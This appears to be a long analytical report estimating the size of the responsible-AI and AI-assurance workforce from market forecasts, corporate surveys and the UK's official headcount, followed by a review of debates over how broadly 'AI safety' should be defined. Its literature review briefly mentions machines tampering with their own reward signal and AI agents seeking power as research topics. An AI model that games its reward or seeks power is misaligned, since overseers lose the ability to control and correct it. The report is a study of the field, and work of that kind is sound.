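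The ratio of market size to safety funding is also falling quickly, because safety grants grew much faster between 2025 and 2026 than the market's 37% a year. At that rate, the market MarketsandMarkets describes would be worth about $2.6 billion in 2026. Safety funders expect to commit about $1.53 billion that year, which would reduce the ratio to 1.7, or to 2.2 if Coefficient Giving's grants are spread over two years.

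These ratios compare grants with revenue, which includes the vendor's profit. Neither figure includes what companies spend on their own staff, such as Anthropic's alignment team or a bank's fairness analysts. A comparison of total spending would have to include these internal budgets, which might be larger than either the grants or the sales.

The difference between the estimates is tiny compared with total spending on AI. Gartner puts that spending at $1.76 trillion worldwide in 2025, more than half of it on infrastructure. MarketsandMarkets' total is about 0.1% of Gartner's figure, and the safety grants are about 0.03%.

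### Converting revenue into people

Revenue can be converted into a rough staff count for comparison with McAleese's tally of about 1,100 people. If each employee costs or brings in $300,000 a year, $1.92 billion corresponds to 6,400 people, or 9,600 at $200,000 each. Responsible AI would then employ about six to nine times as many people as McAleese counted. The per-employee figures are assumed round numbers for skilled technical work, and the table shows how the result changes with the market estimate used.

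| Market figure for 2025 | Ratio to $492M in safety grants | Notional staff at $300,000 to $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Governance platforms, Gartner | 0.3 | 520 to 780 |
| Responsible AI, Knowledge Sourcing | 2.2 | 3,600 to 5,400 |
| Responsible AI, MarketsandMarkets | 3.9 | 6,400 to 9,600 |
| Governance software, Forrester | 8.6 | 14,200 to 21,300 |
| Eight overlapping markets, wrongly added | 32 | 52,500 to 78,800 |

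The same method can produce estimates from about 500 people to almost 80,000, though the last row is plainly a mistake and the others cover somewhat different markets.

Revenue would be a poor measure of staff even if the market totals were right. A vendor also spends income on computing, advertising, offices and salespeople, and may keep some as profit. A start-up can employ more people than its sales could pay for, because investors cover the difference. A large company such as IBM or Microsoft may sell governance tools as part of a bigger package, so somebody has to decide how much of the price to count as responsible AI. Software also needs fewer people for each extra dollar of sales than consulting does, because a company that has written a bias-testing program can sell it to a hundred more banks without hiring a hundred more engineers.

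Other omissions cause revenue to understate the amount of work. A vendor's sales do not cover the work of a bank employee who reads an audit and decides what to do about it. Free software brings in no revenue directly, no matter how many people write or use it. In 2025, the consulting firm Infosys released a free toolkit that checks AI systems for biased outputs, privacy breaches and other problems, and the monitoring company Arthur AI released a free tool for evaluating models. A broad count of people should include the engineers who built these tools, but sales figures may not reflect their work.

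Applying the conversion to the safety grants gives some idea of its error. At the same cost per head, $492 million would pay for 1,640 to 2,460 people, or 1.5 to 2.2 times McAleese's tally, even though many people in the tally work for AI companies or governments and don't depend on these grants. The comparison is rough because the tally is probably too low and grants also pay for computing and for work in later years. But if the conversion overstates staff where there is a list to check it against, it can't be relied on for responsible AI, where no such list exists.

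### Evidence of real demand

The strongest argument for the market figures is that companies do pay for bias testing, monitoring and audits, and have reason to keep paying. The clearest example is New York City, where yearly bias audits of hiring tools give auditors repeat business. MarketsandMarkets describes how Holistic AI tests hiring models for different outcomes across race, ethnicity and gender, and documents its method. It calls this the first mandatory, recurring commercial market for responsible-AI compliance. Technavio also says that local bias-audit laws have created direct commercial demand for auditing.

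Other products automate work that companies would otherwise do by hand. MarketsandMarkets' main example is Credo AI, whose software turns legal requirements into automatic checks. When a bank registers a new AI model, the software identifies which rules apply. It then tests the model against those rules before the bank puts it into use, blocks it if it fails, and stores the evidence for regulators. According to MarketsandMarkets, banks reported saving weeks of paperwork on each model. This is a secondhand account of a vendor's success story, but the task is real, since banks had to document their models long before anyone sold responsible-AI products.

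Large companies have also bought firms that specialize in this work. In 2024, Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence, and Snowflake, a data company, acquired TruEra, which tests and explains AI models. The deals show interest in the technology, but they can't be used to confirm the size of the market because the buyers did not disclose what they paid.

Subscription prices offer a rough check on the market totals. MarketsandMarkets says that large companies pay $100,000 to $500,000 a year for a governance platform. If its $1.92 billion total came entirely from such subscriptions, there would be 3,840 to 19,200 customers worldwide. Gartner's $155 million would mean 310 to 1,550. Even the lower range would be a real market, and neither is implausible given the number of large banks, insurers and hospital groups.

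Gartner's evidence that the products work is less convincing. In a 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance. Well-run companies may be more likely to buy the software, and Gartner sells advice on which platform to choose.

Demand that depends on regulation can also arrive late. MarketsandMarkets' forecast, dated September 2026, still lists August 2025 to August 2027 as the period when the European Union will enforce its rules on high-risk AI, and describes a provisional agreement to change those dates as likely to add "urgency". The change was already law by then, and it moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that had planned to buy compliance software in 2026 can now wait another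 year, so the sales forecast for 2026 may come later or not at all.

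## Company surveys, job data and official industry counts

Researchers can ask companies who is in charge of responsible AI and what they spend on it, including on their own staff, rather than adding up vendors' sales. But most surveys report percentages of companies, and converting those into a number of people requires knowing how many people each company has on the work. The British government has published a headcount of about 12,600 people in AI assurance, though it probably includes many who spend most of their time on something else.

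### Roles and budgets in the AI Index survey

Stanford HAI's AI Index team and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and again in 2025. The survey covered many industries in several regions, but not China. Stanford HAI gives the results as percentages, without the underlying number of companies.

In 2025, 17% of respondents said dedicated AI governance roles had the main responsibility for governing AI at their company, up from 14% a year earlier. Information security had that responsibility at 21% of companies, risk and compliance at 19%, and data and analytics teams at 13%. At 5% of companies, no one had been assigned it.

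Stanford HAI's list of highlights summarizes this result by saying that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but the chart shows the share of companies rising from 14% to 17%, a relative increase of about 21%. Neither percentage measures growth in jobs, because a company that makes one person head of AI governance counts the same as one that hires a department of fifty. If those fifty people work under the head of information security, their company may not count at all.

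A written policy is even weaker evidence that a company has responsible-AI staff. The share of companies without any responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, based on how many answered "have not implemented" when asked about the effects of such policies. Yet the average company scored only 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale, where 2 means that a company is still working its practices into the organisation and 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place.

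Of the companies surveyed in 2025, 71% were working to reduce the risk of inaccurate outputs, 61% cybersecurity risks, 53% compliance risks and 44% privacy risks. Only 23% were working on explainability and 22% on equity and fairness, the latter down from 29% the year before. The survey also had a new category for autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, which 29% were working to reduce. This category is the closest to the subject of a narrow count, although it would also cover a customer-service program that issues refunds it shouldn't. These figures are shares of companies, not of budgets, but they suggest that much of corporate responsible AI is quality control and security. A company's responsible-AI budget is therefore a poor guide to what it spends on fairness.

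Respondents also said how much they expected to invest in putting responsible AI into practice. The money could go to hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, or paying for legal services. The last column below is 100% minus the other columns.

| Company's yearly revenue | Under $1M | $1M to $5M | $5M to $10M | $10M to $25M | $25M or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1B | 40% | 40% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
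| $1B to $10B | 22% | 37% | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| $10B to $30B | 12% | 32% | 22% | 21% | 13% |
| $30B or more | 3% | 15% | 23% | 18% | 41% |

The figures for the smallest companies look high. Even if every company in the first row spent the minimum for its range, and the 2% in the last column spent nothing, the average would be $1.55 million. At that average, about 1,240 companies would spend $1.92 billion, as much as MarketsandMarkets estimates the whole world paid responsible-AI vendors in 2025. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the survey also counts spending on staff and lawyers. But far more than 1,240 companies have revenue under $1 billion, and most of them surely don't have $1.55 million to spend on this. The respondents were probably large for their category, unusually interested in AI, or both.

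### IBM's survey of ethics spending

The largest totals are based on a percentage from *The AI ethics trust engine*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value published in October 2025. IBM and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries. The executives said AI ethics made up 7.0% of their organisations' AI spending in 2024, and they expected the share to rise to 8.6% in 2025.

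IBM counted training, tools, personnel, outside consultants and research as spending on ethics. It published the wording of several questions, such as "To what degree have you adopted the following AI ethics-specific mechanisms today?", but not of the question about spending.

The IBM Institute for Business Value also claims that companies consistently spend more on ethics than they predict, citing an earlier forecast for 2024 of only 4.3%, which was lower than the actual figure. It suggests that good early results persuaded companies to increase their budgets. But the forecast came from a 2024 survey and the actual figure from the 2025 one, and IBM does not say that the same companies answered both, so some of the difference may come from asking different people.

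The spending figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Only 35% of executives said their organisation had even partly adopted a dedicated AI ethics team. The figure was 43% for stated ethical principles and 26% for "ambassadors" who promote AI ethics within the business. Yet when IBM divided the organisations into four groups by ethics spending, only the lowest group spent 5% or less of its AI budget on ethics. If each group had about a quarter of the organisations, roughly 75% spent at least 6%, so at least 40% must have spent that much without a dedicated team.

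This is possible, because engineers who test a model for errors, or lawyers who check where its data came from, can do ethics work without belonging to an ethics team. But some of the executives may have guessed. They came from more than 19 kinds of job, and probably not all of them knew what share of the AI budget went to ethics.

### Multiplying the percentage by AI spending

Turning IBM's percentage into dollars requires a figure for total AI spending, and published figures vary widely. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites studies suggesting that the global AI industry might reach $184 billion in 2024. Gartner's figures for 2025 are $283 billion for AI software and $1.76 trillion for all AI spending. The table multiplies each of these figures by IBM's percentage for the same year, then converts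 the result into a number of people using the cost per head applied earlier to vendor revenue.

| Spending figure used | IBM's share for ethics | Implied ethics spending | Notional staff at $300,000 to $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI industry in 2024, $184B | 7.0% | $12.9B | 43,000 to 64,000 |
| AI software in 2025, $283B | 8.6% | $24.3B | 81,000 to 122,000 |
| All AI spending in 2025, $1,760B | 8.6% | $151B | 505,000 to 757,000 |

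The last row gives about 300 times the known grants for narrow AI safety in 2025 and at least 450 times as many people as McAleese counted. Every other method gives a much smaller total.

The total is wrong mostly because the percentage and the spending figure cover different kinds of spending. More than half of Gartner's $1.76 trillion pays for infrastructure, such as the data centres that cloud companies build and rent out. IBM's executives were describing their own organisations' AI budgets, so the 8.6% for ethics doesn't apply to the cost of a data centre. If a bank rents computing from one of these centres, the total may also count that computing twice, first in the cloud company's construction costs and again in the bank's AI budget.

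The 8.6% figure gives more believable results for a single company. IBM Institute for Business Value estimates that AI takes 10 to 12% of IT spending, so spending 8.6% of that on ethics would take about 1% of the IT budget. The trade publication People Matters reports that a later IBM study put AI at just under 15% of IT budgets in 2025, which would raise the ethics share to about 1.3%. A company with a $100 million IT budget would then spend between $0.9 million and $1.3 million on AI ethics, enough for three to six people if it all went to staff.

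### What the multiplication assumes

Even with a better spending figure, the calculation would depend on every executive meaning the same thing by ethics. The IBM Institute for Business Value defines AI ethics to include privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness, environmental sustainability, value alignment and the misuse of technology. This is broader than what researchers usually mean by AI ethics, and it includes much of what other people call safety. IBM took the definition from an internal glossary and offers it as a reference point, acknowledging that people use the terms differently. It doesn't say that the executives saw the definition before they answered.

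Researchers interviewed 30 senior business leaders in three sectors for the UK's DSIT and found that each sector had its own vocabulary. People in recruitment were used to "ethical AI", perhaps because discrimination is a common worry there. Self-driving vehicle makers more often used "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI", and people in finance preferred "risk management" and "governance". If IBM asked all of them about ethics spending, the recruitment firm would probably include its bias tests, but the bank might leave out a similar test because its risk department had paid for it.

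The calculation also assumes that the sample represents all spending on AI. Of IBM's respondents, 31% were in Europe outside the UK and Ireland, 15% in North America and 10% in Greater China, which probably doesn't match where companies spend money on AI. Company size causes a larger problem. Suppose one company spends 10% of a $1 million AI budget on ethics, and another spends 1% of a $1 billion budget. The average of the two percentages is 5.5%, which would imply about $55 million of combined ethics spending, but they actually spend $10.1 million. If IBM's 7.0% is a simple average like this, it could be far too high for the industry as a whole, because a few very large companies account for so much of the money.

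The limited evidence on the largest AI developers supports the same conclusion. Glass.ai's disputed count for Olson found that full-time safety staff made up no more than 3.4% of employees at four leading laboratories, less than half of IBM's 7% figure for ethics spending. Staff and spending are different measures, but the count gives no reason to think that these laboratories spend that share of their large budgets on ethics. IBM also sells AI governance software and consulting, so it has an interest in showing that its customers' competitors already pay for them.

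The largest totals are often easy to mistake for new money and new jobs. Stanford HAI reports that 60% of organisations in the AI Index survey said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, influenced their responsible-AI decisions, while only 43% named the EU's AI Act. Companies already employed people to comply with the privacy law before the recent growth of AI, and some of those people now do the same work under a new label.

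In a case study from the IBM Institute for Business Value, a team at a global financial company reviewed an algorithm used in pricing loans. The team checked whether each of the model's 165 pieces of information could plausibly affect a borrower's ability to repay, and the company removed three that had no causal link. This is fairness work under almost any definition, and a broad count should include the time it took. But the company may not have needed new staff for the review, since banks already had people checking their models. Whether the job is new matters for claims about how quickly the field is growing, and for adding responsible-AI staff to an existing count of privacy lawyers and risk managers, but not for a count of people at one date.

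### Part-time and embedded staff

Fidelity Investments, an American financial company, spreads its responsible-AI work across so many departments that even a careful count would depend on the method. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, each business line has a dedicated team that develops uses for AI and manages vendors. Outside consultants advise these teams, and compliance and risk officers with specialized AI training monitor them. An AI Center of Excellence takes part at every step, from choosing a vendor to evaluating the model. It is part of the data department but has representatives from every business unit, including lawyers, auditors and security staff.

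IBM gives no headcounts for Fidelity, but invented numbers for a company with the same structure show the problem. Suppose the company's centre has four full-time staff and ten representatives who each work for it half a day a week. Suppose also that 50 compliance officers outside the centre spend 5% of their time on AI.

| Method of counting | People |
|---|---|
| Full-time staff of the centre | 4 |
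| Everyone who contributes, in FTE | 7.5 |
| Everyone who contributes, each as a whole person | 64 |
| The same, plus ten business-line teams of eight | 144 |

A job-title search would probably find the first four people. A company that wanted to look responsible could truthfully say that 64 people "work on responsible AI", eight or nine times the FTE figure. A claim of 144 would be harder to defend, because the business-line teams mostly build and buy AI systems that other people check.

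The software company SAS has a more visible programme. Its Data Ethics Practice is a named team under a vice president, which gives outsiders a starting point for counting staff. But the team advises customers on governance as well as helping SAS's own employees. If customers pay for the advice, the same staff could be included in a count of internal ethics teams while their work is also included in an estimate of vendor revenue.

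### The UK's count of AI assurance firms

DSIT published the best official headcount in November 2024. It estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees. Their gross value added, which is roughly the value of what they produce minus what they buy from other businesses, was £1.01 billion. The firms were of four types:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
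| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services. Its count therefore omits organisations like the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and can have little overlap with McAleese's tally. Even so, DSIT's figure of 12,572 is about 11 times the 1,109 people McAleese counted worldwide.

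The consulting firm Frontier Economics made the estimate, and DSIT published its economic assessment as an annex to the main report. Frontier had earlier helped count "data assurance" firms, which help other businesses trust the data they use. Frontier's *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes how it and Glass.ai searched the web for how over two million British businesses described their own services. An independent report on the UK government's website gives the result as 890 firms with 30,000 staff, more than twice the later staff figure for AI assurance.

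If Frontier found AI assurance firms the same way, it would have included them based on what they claimed to sell. That would be a reasonable way to find firms, but a company's website rarely shows how many of its employees do each kind of work. A software company with one page about bias testing might have two or two hundred people doing that work.

It is unclear whether the 12,572 are all of the firms' employees or only those who work on assurance. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of "AI assurance activities", which suggests that Frontier tried to exclude the firms' other business. According to DSIT, specialised firms and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or between two and three each. Diversified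 firms must employ many more people than that, so Frontier almost certainly counted only some of their staff.

The figures for AI developers seem less carefully compiled. DSIT attributes £0.36 billion of the value added to the specialised companies. If their employees produce as much per head as the others, these companies have about 4,500 people, and the 225 developers have about 7,600, or 34 each. But the totals in Perspective Economics' *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* imply that the average British AI firm had only 17 employees of any kind in 2023. The developers in the assurance count may be larger than average, but an average of 34 people working on assurance alone is still hard to believe. The count probably includes many people who mainly build AI.

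The full count of 12,572 also looks large relative to the industry. Perspective Economics estimates that the UK's AI sector employed 64,539 people in 2023, so the count would be about a fifth of that workforce. The two studies may define the sector differently, but a fifth is far more than the 3.4% that Glass.ai found at the large laboratories.

The next table shows how the total changes if developers' staff spend only a quarter or a tenth of their time on assurance. Those fractions are invented, and the division between types of firm comes from the calculation above.

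| Who counts | People | Multiple of McAleese's 1,109 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in DSIT's estimate | 12,572 | 11.3 |
| Developers' staff at a quarter | about 6,900 | 6.2 |
| Developers' staff at a tenth | about 5,700 | 5.2 |
| Specialised companies only | about 4,500 | 4.0 |

Even the lowest figure, which covers one country, is four times the worldwide tally of AI safety staff. This is much better evidence for a large broad count than the market forecasts. But AI assurance also includes general performance testing, staff training and advice on company procedures, so the figure doesn't count only people working on bias, opacity and privacy. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. Familiarity doesn't measure spending, but firms probably sell more of the services their customers have heard of.

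Official industry counts can be more precise. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* estimates that 93 specialist providers of software security employ 7,960 FTEs "specifically in cyber security roles", and that the wider group of 867 firms employs about 19,940. Counting only these roles excludes accountants and salespeople. The figures still include cybersecurity staff who don't work on software security, so they overstate the number who do, but this remaining error is easier to understand.

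### Later versions of the UK figure

The government has not replaced its 2024 estimate. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) repeats the figures of 524 companies and £1.01 billion, and rounds the workforce to 12,500. It also says that the 2024 analysis identified "161 UK-based assurance firms", but does not explain how these relate to the 524. The others may have their headquarters abroad, or the 161 may exclude most AI developers. The number of firms is therefore ambiguous unless a citation specifies which figure it uses.

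The forecasts have changed more than the count. In 2024 DSIT expected the AI assurance market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate, even if many of the existing barriers remained. The 2025 roadmap gives £18.8 billion, but assumes that the barriers to widespread use of AI are removed. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that more people were working in assurance by 2025.

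In June 2026, the technology industry's trade association, techUK, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that over 12,000 people "already work" in British AI assurance. That estimate comes from Frontier's economic study, which Imperial College London dates to May 2024, so it was at least two years old by then. The true number may well have grown, but no newer official count seems to exist.

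Past growth is uncertain too. DSIT notes that an earlier government study found only 17 specialised assurance companies, compared with 84 in 2024, and concludes that the market had grown significantly. Some of that growth is probably real, but the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and researchers who look specifically for assurance companies will find more of them, just as McAleese's later tally found organisations that his first had missed. DSIT also believes that the UK has a larger assurance market, relative to its economy, than the United States, Germany or France, so scaling the British figure up to the world by GDP would give too high an estimate.

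### Which sources can support a headcount

Of these sources, only the UK study can support a headcount. It suggests that between 4,500 and 12,600 people worked for commercial suppliers of AI assurance in Britain around 2024, with the lower end more likely for those who did it full time. The surveys by IBM and the AI Index can show that many companies have policies, budgets and somebody in charge, and which risks companies say they are working on. They don't measure how many people do the work, so no multiplier can turn their results into a headcount.

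Job titles would not be an easy substitute. techUK says that people who work on responsible AI lack clearly defined roles, an established career path and a standard set of skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) similarly describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. One company's "responsible AI lead" may do the same job as another's privacy counsel or model-risk manager. A search for the first title would miss the other two, while a search for all three would include many people who never work on AI.

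The AI Index's question about budgets is the most useful survey question so far, because a budget limits how many people a company can pay. At $200,000 per person, a budget under $5 million covers fewer than 25 people, and 80% of the surveyed companies with revenue under $1 billion have budgets that small. A survey that also asked for FTEs by type of work, and sampled companies of every size, could produce a usable estimate.

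## Whether fairness and privacy work falls under the definition of AI safety

If everyone in DSIT's estimate of British AI assurance worked on AI safety, adding them would make the field about twelve times the size of McAleese's tally. Whether they do depends partly on what "AI safety" means, and so far each count has used its maker's own definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about which definition is best. The most carefully developed argument favors a broad definition, but it supports a very large count less than it first seems to.

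### The argument for defining safety by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. Under it, research on biased hiring is as much a part of the field as research on machines that might escape human control.

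They don't claim that people already use the term this way. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines what they include. Many safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if shown it, but in practice they often treat bias and privacy as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then says that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, likewise says that "AI safety" is now shorthand for work on existential risk, although it also covers more.

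For someone who only wants to follow current usage, this is a reason to prefer a fairly narrow count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask instead which concept it would be best to have. In their view, it should explain what makes typical AI safety research a single field and help reduce the harm that AI causes. They compare the Safety Conception with two rivals. One limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The other limits it to the methods of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood, and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

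The argument has six steps:

1. Most technical work that everybody accepts as AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Methods such as interpretability, or training a model on people's preferences, have no special connection with catastrophe.
2. A definition limited to future catastrophes would therefore exclude much of this work, unless each researcher could show that the results will carry over to future systems.
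3. A definition limited to engineering would exclude theoretical work that people also accept as AI safety, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.
4. The aim of reducing harm covers all of these projects and explains why they form one field. A broader definition would add projects that don't share the aim.
5. The same aim covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and the harms often share a cause. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely what was in the text it learned from.
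6. Researchers who chose projects by how much harm they would prevent would do more good than researchers who ruled some projects out in advance.

The first two steps are the most convincing, and they apply directly to counting. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment and only one added a paragraph about future superintelligence, a count based on stated motives would include that team's paper and exclude the other, although both made the same contribution. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, because the people who write such paragraphs mostly accept the catastrophic definition already.

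The sixth step is weaker. It compares a community that ranks every project correctly with communities that do the same under a restriction, so the first community wins almost by definition. Real funders can't rank projects that well, and some may do better by specialising. A narrow safety field also doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of fairness research, since another field can do it, just as a cancer charity doesn't set back malaria research by ignoring it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the boundary affects whom governments consult. If ministers invite "AI safety experts" to advise on all of AI's harms, excluding the people who study discrimination does real damage.

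They also propose that AI laboratories should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues. Both changes would make the boundary between ethics and safety harder to measure, because ethics conferences and team pages are among the few places where outsiders can see it.

### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of published research. Their later comparison of safety and ethics took 383 safety papers from this review.

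In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to combine a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. The two authors screened titles and abstracts, then read full texts, and kept 383 papers, about 14%. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or were useful in only one application.

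The review sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier working when some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines tampering with their own reward signal, and contained the few papers directly about existential risk. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which summarises the review, adds that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a way of reducing risk.

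Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that treating AI safety as work on existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. The first drawback matters most for estimates of the field's size. Many people associate existential risk with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. An engineer who works full-time on making medical software robust may share neither outlook and never call herself a safety researcher. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that existential risk still needs research and debate.

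The review is good evidence that plenty of safety research does not concern extinction, but its sample is a poor basis for estimating the proportion. Searching for "robust" was bound to find papers on noise and outliers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also omit most preprints and forum posts, where researchers on existential risk do much of their writing.

It also offers little evidence on whether fairness belongs in the field. The search had no term for fairness, bias or privacy, so it could find papers on these subjects only if they also used one of its safety terms. It did find some privacy research, including methods that make a trained model forget particular data. But the paper recommends treating AI safety as part of technological safety in general, alongside aviation and medicine. That is closer to the engineering definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini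 reject as too narrow, than to a definition that covers every kind of harm.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) suggests that neither harm nor catastrophic risk would be easy to use as a test of what counts as AI safety. It examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that only 28 of them, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk, while 37% described no harm of any kind. The abstracts of that 37% typically named an attack or an output but not the people it might affect. Going only by the abstracts, an analyst would count 28 papers under a definition based on catastrophic risk and about 1,375 under one based on harm. The analyst would have to guess the purpose of the other 800 or so from their topics.

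### Failures outside the model

Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. The article appeared in *Science* as the British government was setting up its AI taskforce and planning its first AI safety summit. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, explains that this approach means studying a system's risks together with the wider social systems it is part of. Lazar and Nelson also wanted safety to cover risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The first proposal is about methods, and the second is about which harms count. A researcher could take a sociotechnical approach to studying how tired operators misuse an autopilot, for example, without working on discrimination.

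Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that November to put the idea into practice. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the workshop brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) takes three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot and compares each with case studies of real failures.

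They used self-driving cars to illustrate safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber expected its software to make mistakes and had put an operator in the car to catch them, but the operator was distracted by a phone. Managers could check how operators behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. In both cases, people didn't use a safety feature as its designers had intended.

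Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new kind of cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. According to Raji and Dobbe, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the project closed.

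These cases strongly support broader methods, but they are barely relevant to whether fairness work counts as AI safety. A pedestrian's death is a safety failure under almost any definition except one limited to catastrophes.

The third case does involve privacy. Netflix exposed subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been so willing to compromise if American law did not protect video records unusually well. The case is hard to fit into a definition based on accidents because Netflix benefited from a design that put other people at risk. Its system had not malfunctioned as the cleaning robot does when it knocks over a vase.

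Raji and Dobbe would also include harm done while a system is being built, such as collecting millions of faces without permission or paying people badly to label disturbing images. The Safety Conception covers these harms because it mentions development as well as deployment. ETO mostly excludes them.

### The case for a narrower concept

A definition based on harm alone may include nearly all quality control. Stopping an AI navigation app from sending drivers the long way round prevents a small harm from an AI system, and so does fixing a speech recogniser that garbles surnames. As companies add AI to more of their software, more ordinary software testing would count as AI safety. Other definitions have the same problem, including the one in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, which defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to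 people or the environment from a system's outcomes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their definition is so broad that it is trivial. They reply that it excludes much AI ethics work, including research on who may legitimately exercise power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI might help people flourish. It also excludes arguments over whether a particular outcome is harmful, since safety researchers generally take that as settled and ask how to prevent the outcome. The reply is sound but limited, because it excludes philosophical and political work without affecting the navigation app example.

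The word "aimed" in their definition gives a better answer, because a programmer who fixes the app to keep its customers isn't aiming to reduce harm. But companies usually want both to keep customers and to reduce harm, and an outsider counting staff can't see either motive.

Safety engineers would instead set a threshold, since they usually call a system safe when its risk of harm is acceptable for its use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* takes the same view, noting that people would accept different harms in a school and in a hospital. A threshold would exclude the detours and the garbled surnames from the field but still include a hiring program that rejects qualified women.

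A definition that excludes the hiring program must restrict the kind of harm it covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, write that safety science, the older discipline behind many industrial standards, has traditionally done this by dealing with harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that "safety" has since undergone concept creep, a term from psychology for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated and intentional aggression among children, but now includes adults shunning a colleague. In AI, they argue, the meaning of safety has widened to include milder harms, such as low mood after using a chatbot, and entirely new kinds of harm.

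Fearnley and Habli list loss of control over a superintelligent system among the new kinds, along with biased hiring and lending. An analyst who cites the engineering tradition to justify a narrow count that excludes fairness should, by the same reasoning, also exclude most research on existential risk.

They don't conclude that the widening is a mistake, since a company that has to consider more kinds of harm may also have to say more clearly which ones it has dealt with, and for whom. But they warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless". They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote Reed Albergotti of Semafor, who asked readers to imagine that the agency responsible for physical safety in American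 workplaces also had to prevent discrimination there.

Restricting the subject is also practical. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and it is easier to write about one hazard than about all of them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), some researchers leave out lesser harms for this reason, including bias that a model amplifies by flattering its users. One definition of catastrophe it cites starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

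Another objection to the broad concept is that it would draw effort away from catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders who judge by merit would still choose it if it prevents more harm than other projects do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, so a reader who thinks it does has some reason to be wary of the broad concept.

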